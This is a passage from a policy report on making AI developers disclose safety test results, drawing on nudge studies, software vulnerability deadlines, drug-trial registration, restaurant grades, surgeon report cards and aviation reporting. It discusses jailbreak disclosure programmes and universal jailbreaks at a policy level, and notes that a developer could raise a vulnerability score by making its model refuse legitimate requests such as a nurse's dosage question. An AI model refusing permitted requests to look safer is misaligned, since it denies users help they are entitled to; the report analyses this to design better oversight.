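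The evidence for defaults holds up better after correction than the evidence for most nudges. Mertens and colleagues grouped defaults with other changes to the structure of a choice, and Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate for that group is 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence does not settle whether the group's average effect is above zero, but for nudges that only give people information, Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect.

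Critics, including the research-methods blog Data Colada, also doubt that a single average means much for interventions with so little in common. One of the 447 effects, for example, comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more when served bigger portions. Maier and colleagues, replying in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, accepted that the issue was important.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the objection further. About 91% of the observed effects are positive, but the corrected averages come out near zero because the statistical models assume that the true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, the models fit the data only if a great many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But perhaps most nudges work slightly and a few work very well, in which case there may be few missing negative results. It isn't possible to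 tell from the data alone which is right. Replication Index's own estimate for the positive effects is 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. That seems a fair defence of the published successes, but it leaves out the nudges that backfired, so a regulator can't use it to predict the effect of a new one.

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and found no evidence that climate nudges work. Jachimowicz and colleagues had already found that defaults had weaker effects on environmental choices.

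DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, largely avoided having to guess at missing studies by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for governments. Across these 126 randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication in the journals, which small studies made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. These figures are for nudges in general, so they don't give a corrected number for defaults.

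Comparing academic nudge trials with those run by nudge units also directly measures what happens when people choose which results to publish. The academic trials had something like opt-in disclosure, since researchers and journals decided which ones appeared. Nudges looked about six times as effective in the published record as in the nudge units' complete record. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication accounts for about 5 of the 7.3 percentage points between the two, which could happen even if every published number was accurate. AI developers have a stronger commercial interest in good results than most academics do, so their voluntary reports could easily be as selective.

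A regulator shouldn't expect a new default to change choices by 27 points. *The Limits of Defaults* also notes that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects than the early ones. But the pension result is hard to explain away, and the corrected averages are for nudges in general, so they don't show that defaults have no effect.

### What people make of silence

Unraveling depends on readers who assume the worst about missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, all senders with a number above 1 would reveal it, and receivers would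 take silence to mean 1.

The players didn't behave that way. Senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough when they saw no number. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected of each other. How much senders hid was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were right on average. Hiding a bad number was therefore a sensible response to trusting receivers. AI developers study their customers professionally, so they are unlikely to be worse than the players at predicting such responses.

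Researchers can also use the game to estimate how many readers are credulous, meaning that they infer nothing from silence. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and reveal everything else. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, which is what a sceptical receiver who understands the senders would guess. A credulous receiver guesses 3, the average of all five numbers. If the average guess is 2, receivers are behaving as if a third of them were credulous.

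In the earlier example, developers under opt-in disclosure left flaws unrepaired once more than 36% or 43% of buyers were credulous, depending on the cost of repair. Those thresholds correspond to average guesses of about 2.04 and 2.14 in the game. A small difference in how people respond to silence could therefore determine whether a developer repairs a flaw. Laboratory experiments in which players guess numbers for small sums can show that many people are too trusting, but they can't show whether the share of credulous buyers of AI models is above or below these thresholds.

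Jin and colleagues found the excessive trust among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. In a laboratory, a researcher can show receivers the hidden number after every round, and they can learn from it. People who use an AI model rarely get such feedback. If the developer hides a bad result on jailbreaks, most customers will never learn what the result was, or even that there was one. Large corporate customers that run their own tests are probably better placed to become suspicious.

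Many receivers in the game weren't suspicious enough, even though they could see that the sender had stayed silent. Making a developer's refusal visible therefore works only if people notice the refusal and understand it. A line in a government database stating that a developer declined to publish might have little effect. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI models, that could mean a plain notice where customers compare products, stating that an evaluator tested the model and that the developer refused to release the result.

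### From individuals to AI companies

No published experiment appears to have varied the disclosure default for AI developers. Any forecast therefore has to start with why defaults work on individuals and which of those reasons would apply to a company.

Inertia probably applies least. An employee may never get round to the pension forms, but a developer preparing a release has staff who decide what goes into the model report. If a bad result could lose the company customers, someone will fill in the opt-out form. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article reviewing research on nudging, reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. A default that is easy to opt out of would therefore mostly lead developers to publish results that nobody felt strongly about, such as a middling score for a minor update or a finding that nobody had time to write up.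 Publishing these would still be useful, because outsiders could follow trends, but the worst results would stay hidden.

By contrast, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that defaults were weaker when the choice had real financial consequences for participants. But those consequences were things like giving up part of the payment for taking part in a study, which is very different from delaying a product launch.

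Endorsement could influence companies to some extent. A developer may take a government institute's default as a sign of what the institute expects, and may want to stay on good terms with it. The default would have less influence on a developer that thinks the institute doesn't understand its technology.

A publishing default may influence the people around a developer more than the developer itself. If customers, journalists and employees are used to seeing results for every model, a missing result looks like something the company has taken away. This would make them more suspicious of silence, so the default would put some pressure even on a company that weighs every decision carefully.

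A rule can also make refusing take more effort. Under "comply or explain" corporate governance codes, such as Britain's, a listed company must either follow each recommendation or explain publicly why it hasn't.

Under a similar rule for safety test results, an AI developer could write "security reasons" every time it withheld a result. A stricter version might require it to name the test, describe the harm publication would do, and give a date by which the result could be published. The developer would then find it harder to reuse the same wording, and readers could check whether it had kept to the date.

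An evaluator that tests many models could run the missing experiment. For each model, it would randomly give the developer an opt-in or opt-out form, then count the results published. If developers publish 30% of results under opt-in, about 50 results in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 27 percentage points. The same chance of detecting a rise of 1.4 points would require about 17,000 results in each group. The real requirements would be higher, because a developer's decisions about its different models aren't independent. Since there are few large developers, the experiment could detect only a large effect.

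The evaluator would also need to measure effects other than publication. If it randomly assigned developers to a form before they agreed to the test, it could see whether those offered the opt-out form were more likely to refuse testing altogether. It could retest every model some months later, including those with unpublished results, to see which flaws the developers had fixed.

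## Software security: what publication deadlines did to patching and to attacks

Most of the experiments on defaults involved individuals with little at stake. Software vendors are a closer match for AI developers. Since at least the 1990s, outsiders have found security flaws in vendors' products and published them, often against the vendors' wishes. Researchers have measured how publication changed the speed of repairs and the number of attacks.

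Anyone with a copy of a program can look for flaws in it, so a vendor can't avoid bad news about its software by not testing. The evidence from software is therefore mostly about how vendors fix flaws, and is of little use for judging whether publication discourages companies from running their own tests.

### From private reports to deadlines

In the 1980s, someone who found a software flaw could tell the vendor privately, but the vendor didn't have to act. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began accepting such reports in 1988. By the 1990s some researchers had lost patience and turned to full disclosure, publishing all the details of a flaw at once in places such as the Bugtraq mailing list. This gave vendors a strong reason to hurry, but it also gave attackers the details before users had a patch to fix the flaw.

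The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor first and the public later. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe both steps as accepted good practice in computer security. They also point out that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, so someone else may still find it.

The delay needs an end date, or a vendor could put off publication forever by never fixing the flaw. CERT/CC settled on 45 days in 2000. Google Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software from any company, gives vendors 90 days. Before that, Google's researchers let vendors choose the end date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), vendors in that period took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some others.

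### One flaw, from report to phone

On 1 September 2025, Project Zero told Samsung about a flaw in the software that decodes images on its phones. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* records that Samsung had a fix 36 days later, on 7 October, but that the first phone known to have received it, an S24 Ultra, got it only on 28 October.

The deadline for this flaw was 30 November. Because Samsung met it, the technical details were due to become public on 6 November, 30 days after the fix, which gave users some time to install the update. If Samsung had missed the deadline, Project Zero would have published the details without a patch, unless Samsung had promised a fix within another 14 days. If Samsung had refused to fix the flaw, Project Zero would have published the details along with its own assessment of Samsung's answer, so a vendor can't keep a report private by calling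 it unimportant.

The public could learn long before November that this flaw existed. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline for each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Many products contain code from other companies, and Willis hoped that the makers of those products would see the notice and ask for the fix sooner. The notice contains no technical details, and Willis calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It also lets outsiders see that a vendor has received a report and hasn't yet fixed the flaw, even if the vendor says nothing.

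### How publication affected repairs

The best evidence on how disclosure affects patching comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made vendors that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137%, or about 2.4 times as likely, and estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

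Suppose an unpublished flaw has a 1% chance of being patched on any given day. After 45 days, 36% of such flaws will have a patch. If publication makes the daily chance 2.4 times as high, or 2.4%, then 66% will.

Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so some of this difference may have other causes. People might publish serious flaws sooner, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch those faster anyway. They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. They suggested that CERT/CC had better contacts at the vendors and provided useful analysis of each flaw, so part of the speed may come from a competent go-between.

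By Project Zero's own count, vendors fixed 85% of the flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2025 within 90 days, or 96.9% counting fixes made during the 14-day extension. Project Zero also says that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another issued security updates twice as regularly.

These figures have no comparison group. Vendors might have fixed many of the same flaws within 90 days anyway, especially since Project Zero writes detailed reports and often helps with the patch. Project Zero also believes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which people shift effort to whatever is measured. Vendors may therefore have fixed the flaws Project Zero reported faster partly by fixing others more slowly.

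Project Zero's several rule changes are informative because the team and most of the vendors stayed the same. In 2020 the team began to publish details automatically on day 90, even if the fix came early, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported. A vendor that patched on day 20 would give users 70 days to install the update before the details came out, so Project Zero expected vendors to patch earlier. But *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*, a news article about the next change, quotes Willis as writing that the team "didn't observe a significant shift in patch development timelines".

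The early-announcement trial has also had modest results so far. The last two rows of the table come from Project Zero's 2025 list and its 2026 list, *Reporting Transparency*, and cover only flaws whose 90 days had run out by the lists' latest updates.

| When Project Zero reported the flaw | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025, mostly without early announcement | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) |
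| June to December 2025, with early announcement | 38 | 24 (63%) |
| January to early August 2026, with early announcement | 46 | 37 (80%) |

The numbers are small and the mix of products changes from year to year, so the trial probably didn't slow vendors down, but there is no sign that it made them faster. Some of the worst delays were at Google itself. Three flaws in its Pixel phones took about 200 days to fix, and five of the six overdue flaws on the November 2026 list were in Android or Pixel. Willis mainly wanted to get fixes onto people's devices sooner. It is hard to judge whether that happened, because Project Zero knows when the first device received the fix for only 11 of the 57 fixed flaws on the 2026 list.

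### How publication affected attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks recorded by 14 honeypots. These are decoy computers with no real users, so any attempt to exploit a flaw on one is an attack. The study counted attacks on each of 328 randomly chosen known flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers used only 44 of the flaws.

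Some flaws became public during the study while others stayed secret. Publication was followed by about 0.74 more attacks per computer per day, relative to flaws still secret. A regression that adjusted for differences between flaws gave a much smaller increase of 0.11, which could well be due to chance.

The estimates for patches are less consistent. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day in the simple comparison but increased them by 0.17 a day in the regression. When Arora and colleagues accounted for how long each patch had been out, the estimate became a reduction of about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to reconcile with averages below one.

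Patches can help attackers target users who are slow to install them, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. When a flaw became public together with its patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch.

Secrecy didn't stop attacks either. Of the 153 observations in which a flaw was attacked, 37 involved flaws that were still secret. A later study, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012), used download records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, but the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 afterward.

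So it is unclear whether instant publication does more good than harm. Suppose attackers use an unpatched flaw at a steady rate and stop once a patch is out. If publication brings the patch 2.4 times as fast, it reduces the total number of attacks only if it multiplies the daily rate by less than 2.4. On the honeypots, a secret flaw drew an average of 0.55 attacks per computer per day, and the 0.74 added by publication makes that 2.3 times as many. This is close to break-even, and given the margin of error on the 0.74 alone, the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5.

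A deadline can work better than instant publication because it acts mainly as a threat. If most vendors fix flaws before the deadline, attackers rarely see the details of unpatched ones. Project Zero argues that even the few details it publishes without a patch barely help attackers, because its reports usually cover one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. Project Zero is defending its own policy, but its argument is plausible for this kind of flaw.

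### The PHP leak of October 2026

Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready. In October 2026, that secrecy failed for PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers auditing PHP with the help of AI models had found two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

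Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that information about the flaws leaked one day before the planned disclosure. The patches came out on 21 October. But Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws date from 17 October, so the leak can't explain those attempts. Either somebody had found the flaws independently or the information had leaked earlier.

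Mass activity began soon after the patches appeared, much sooner than the 16-day average on the honeypots. Website operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Damage seems to have been limited at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

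One case can't show whether a shorter or longer period of secrecy would have been better. But it suggests that 90 days may be too long if AI tools help several people find the same flaw at about the same time.

### What is different about AI models

A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, and once a vendor has changed them, anyone can check whether the old attack still works. A flaw in a model is often a tendency to fail some of the time. Suppose that in 12 of 200 test runs a model opens payroll files it was told to avoid, and that after retraining it does so in three of 200. Whether the developer has met its deadline depends on what counts as fixed. Even 200 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. A deadline for models would therefore need a pass mark, set when the finder reports the flaw, and new tests to check whether the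 model meets it.

It is also unclear how much time developers need. A filter that blocks one known jailbreak may take days, while changing what a model tends to do may require retraining it. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws. If so, one deadline for a temporary block and a later one for the underlying repair would make more sense than a single deadline.

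The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, just as the Spectre and Meltdown flaws affected computer processors from several makers. Google extended Project Zero's deadline in ten cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, for which it allowed 216 days. When more companies are involved, coordination takes longer and the secret is more likely to leak.

A developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a working attack puts those copies at risk even after the developer releases a fixed version. Software users who haven't installed an update are exposed in the same way, though most eventually install it or replace the device.

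There may also be too many jailbreaks for individual repairs to matter much. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made a similar objection to disclosing software flaws in 2004, arguing that finding them improved software too little to outweigh the downsides of disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. Disclosure is more useful if it leads the developer to fix a whole class of jailbreaks rather than only the one reported.

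### Publishing a score or a working attack

The evidence on attacks concerns detailed information about particular flaws. It is a reason to delay publishing a working jailbreak, but not much of a reason to withhold a vulnerability score. The case for delay is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because an attacker may only need to copy a jailbreak, while turning one of Project Zero's reports into an attack usually takes a lot of further work.

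| What becomes public | What users and customers can do | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that someone reported a flaw | Ask the developer when it will be fixed | Almost nothing |
| A vulnerability score | Compare models, or switch | A hint about which model to try first |
| A general description of the weakness | Check whether their own product has it | A place to start looking |
| A working attack | Test whether the repair holds | The attack itself |

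Developers could publish the information in the first two rows immediately and the other two after a fix. For the most dangerous attacks, and for open-weight models, the information in the last row might have to stay private permanently, like MLCommons's prompts.

The evidence on repair doesn't transfer easily to safety test scores either. Software vendors patched faster when a specific flaw was public or about to become public. A poor score also puts pressure on a developer, but it doesn't identify a particular flaw to fix or set a deadline for fixing it. Publishing scores might still lead to repairs, but the patching studies can't show that.

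### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

A disclosure deadline can't start until the person who found the flaw has someone to report it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes that paid people for finding flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and get permission before publishing anything. Anthropic's terms applied even to jailbreaks it had already fixed. These programmes made disclosure opt-in by contract, without the publication deadline that made coordinated disclosure work in software.

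Anthropic also had a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone could report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and says the only response was an automated reply. Both writers work in the field and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the terms of the programmes they describe are easy to check.

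They suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. A developer that records a report of a dangerous flaw creates evidence that it knew about the flaw, which could help a victim prove negligence. This resembles the seller who escapes liability by never acquiring the information, but the developer avoids reading someone else's test result.

Unlike most software, a leading AI model usually runs on the developer's computers, so researchers need an account to test it. Looking for harmful answers may break the terms of use, and the developer can close the account or sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted safe harbours, meaning legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would apply only to those who follow established best practices, so that it doesn't excuse carelessness. It matters more for AI than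 it did for software, because a developer that can block outside testing can prevent outsiders from finding anything to disclose.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2025) had already proposed a broader system, with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw may affect. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, moves towards this by sending reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, though developers can still choose not to take part.

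Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start by narrowing their confidentiality agreements. Researchers would keep prompts and harmful answers private, but they could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could warn governments and other affected developers. Developers would also publish the criteria they use to grade a jailbreak's severity, because a company grading its own flaws has an incentive to rate them as minor.

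In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the flaw, after which the clearinghouse would help the finder publish. The PHP leak shows how the notification step could go wrong. Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. A clearinghouse could reduce the risk by first sending each developer a test result for its own model and releasing the attack itself only to the staff who need it to fix the flaw.

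The clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. Researchers could then estimate whether deadlines speed up repairs to AI models, as Arora and colleagues did for software.

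## Medicine, restaurants, hospitals and aviation: before and after reporting rules

The software studies measured what happened after an outsider had found a flaw. A drug company is closer to an AI developer, because it pays for the tests of its own product and sees the results first. Governments have changed the reporting rules for drug trials, restaurants, heart surgeons and pilots. Researchers have compared records before and after those changes, or in places with and without them.

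### Antidepressant trials that went missing

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trials, including the ones that failed. For a long time, the company could choose which trials to write up for medical journals, so the FDA's files contain a fuller record than the one doctors could read. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

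| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in the journals, 48 (94%) looked positive. By the FDA's analysis, only 51% of all 74 trials were positive. The journal articles made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that one of Turner's co-authors, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, had named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979.

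Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the bad results or the journals had rejected them. AI developers publish their own model reports, so rejection by a journal can't explain results missing from those reports.

The 11 trials that journals published as if they were positive are a harder problem for anyone designing a disclosure rule than the 22 unpublished ones. A trial usually measures several outcomes. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on each of ten independent outcomes, it has a 40% chance of looking good on at least one, and the company can then write an article about that one. Turner and colleagues could tell when the outcome had been switched because the companies had told the FDA in advance which one would count.

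### Naming the outcome in advance

Trial registration makes that advance commitment public. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

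Kaplan and Irvin favor the explanation that researchers used to be able to look at their data before deciding which outcome to feature. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the registered main one. If those researchers had been free to choose, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the old rate. Unpublished trials don't seem to explain the change, since 88% of the trials were published, according to BMJ (2015).

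Registration began for everyone at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the drop from 57% to 8%. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but registration may have caused only part of it.

Tests need to be registered as well as published, because only registration fixes in advance what the tester will measure. An AI developer could run the same jailbreak test with 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request, have two different judges mark the answers, and publish only the best of the six scores, which would still be accurate. To prevent this, the developer would have to register the model version, the requests, the number of attempts and the judge before running the test.

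Even then, registration would constrain an AI developer less than a drug company. A large heart trial takes years, so a drug company can't run one privately first to see the result. An AI developer can run a jailbreak test in an afternoon and then register only the tests it knows it will pass. Registration would work better if a third-party evaluator kept the test items secret until the registered run.

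Dahm and colleagues predicted that a compulsory registry would lead companies to run fewer trials. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, trials instead increased from about one a year before 2000 to about two a year afterward. But a public funder with no product to protect paid for these trials, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do.

### A legal deadline that most trials missed

American law also requires many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whatever the results are. Final regulations that took effect in 2017 provided for fines of $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report between March 2018 and September 2019. Only 41% had met the deadline, 23% had reported late, and the rest hadn't reported.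 The compliance rate had not improved since July 2018.

DeVito and colleagues blame a lack of enforcement. That seems right but incomplete, because the pattern of offenders suggests that neglect matters too. Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule far more often than companies did, and the US government's own trials were the least likely to report on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail* (2020). These sponsors generally have less to gain financially from a good result than drug companies do, but they may also have fewer staff to file the paperwork.

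The study didn't compare this figure with the years before the law, so 41% could still be an improvement. It also didn't test whether the missing results were worse than the posted ones.

A duty to publish might be easier to enforce in AI, because there are few large developers and they can all afford compliance staff. DeVito and colleagues run a public website that tracks each sponsor's overdue trials, and they suggest it as a partial substitute for enforcement. This works only because the registry lists which trials exist and when each ended. Without a similar list of AI tests, outsiders couldn't tell which results were overdue.

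### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card showing an A, B or C for hygiene. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others left the choice to the owner. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the two rules in a 2003 study, and defended the policy in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards* (2005). Hygiene scores rose under both rules, and only slightly more where display was compulsory.

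This is about the best real-world support for unraveling, but the conditions were unusually favourable. County inspectors visited every restaurant, so customers knew that a restaurant without a card in the window had a grade its owner preferred not to show. The voluntary rule therefore worked like what this report calls visible refusal. Owners may also have cleaned up in advance because they expected their city to make display compulsory soon.

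Maricopa County in Arizona tried a system closer to true opt-in disclosure in 2011. When an inspector arrives unannounced, the manager can choose whether to receive a letter grade. Many managers declined, and willingness to accept a grade didn't rise steadily with restaurant quality, contrary to the simple theory.

In Los Angeles, customers responded to the grades. Restaurants with an A took in about 5.7% more revenue, while those with a C lost about 1%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003. Some of that increase may have come from more lenient inspectors, since overlooking one small fault can turn a high B into an A.

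Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at how many people went to hospital with foodborne illness, which inspectors don't control. They found that grading cut these cases by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was a standard example of disclosure improving public health.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalysed the result with more data and concluded that it doesn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. When it ended, illness fell sharply in Los Angeles but also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis as if those counties had introduced grade cards, and found the same apparent effect.

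Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply, stood by their original conclusion but confirmed that the fall in Los Angeles is pronounced only in comparison with central and northern California. Compared with the rest of Southern California, it isn't statistically significant. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties as well. That is possible, but the outbreak, which we know happened, is a simpler explanation.

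Ho and colleagues didn't rule out an effect of grading on health. A few outbreaks account for most of the hospital cases, so even their improved methods would probably miss a fairly large benefit. Grades went up and customers paid attention, but nobody knows whether fewer people got sick.

Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, gives reasons to doubt restaurant grades. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York, a good score barely predicted how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection, and the city had moved inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle disputes about grades. An AI safety grade could fail in the same ways if most models get the top mark, or if a score changes a lot when another evaluator repeats the test.

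Where people see a score also matters. San Francisco was already publishing restaurants' hygiene scores when researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show them on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning were less likely to earn a second one. This is some evidence that customers would notice a warning placed where they compare AI models.

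### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Leslie warned against assuming that report cards would work as well in other industries. In Stanford GSB (2005), the magazine of Stanford's business school, Leslie worried that health insurers might chase a good grade even when the criteria didn't suit them. There was already evidence of something similar in heart surgery.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital and under each surgeon. Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by operating on healthier patients. For example, if a surgeon has 80 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die, the overall death rate is 3.6%. Turning away half of the high-risk patients lowers it to 2.9% without making any operation safer.

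Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, which should remove the incentive to turn sicker patients away. But the adjustment covers only what is in the records, and a surgeon who meets a patient may notice frailty that was not recorded.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, and comparing the two states with the rest of the country. Surgeons could not change who was in this group by choosing whom to operate on, so if report cards had improved care, the group as a whole should have done better.

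Patients did worse overall after the report cards were introduced, and the sickest fared worst. Surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but this benefit didn't make up for the harm, and costs rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run. The study covers only two states, elderly patients and the first few years, so it can't rule out that hospitals learned to use the scores better later.

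Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post about this research, suggests that surgeons select patients and improve quality mostly when scores are public. If so, keeping scores private might have avoided the harm by removing the incentive to game them, but it would also have removed the incentive to improve. The evidence is thin, because patients also choose their surgeons once scores are public, and it is hard to separate the effects of their choices from those of the surgeons.

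A developer can similarly improve a vulnerability score by making its model refuse more requests. Users with legitimate requests that sound suspicious, such as a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, are then in the same position as the high-risk patients. Publishing the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses alongside the score would make this much easier to spot, just as counting every heart attack patient did for surgery.

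### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation is the strongest case for the opposite policy, which is to promise confidentiality in order to get information that nobody would otherwise have. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots.

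In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme that promised limited immunity and anonymity to anyone who reported a safety problem. Few people used it. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study for the American nuclear regulator, explains that pilots and controllers didn't trust an agency that could also punish them. So in 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. The new programme was called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

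Each report form has a strip with the sender's name on it. An analyst can use the strip to phone the sender with questions, then tears it off and mails it back as a receipt. If the FAA learns of the incident from another source, it can still find that the sender broke a rule. But a sender who filed within ten days and has the receipt avoids a fine or suspension, provided that the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the sender's first in five years.

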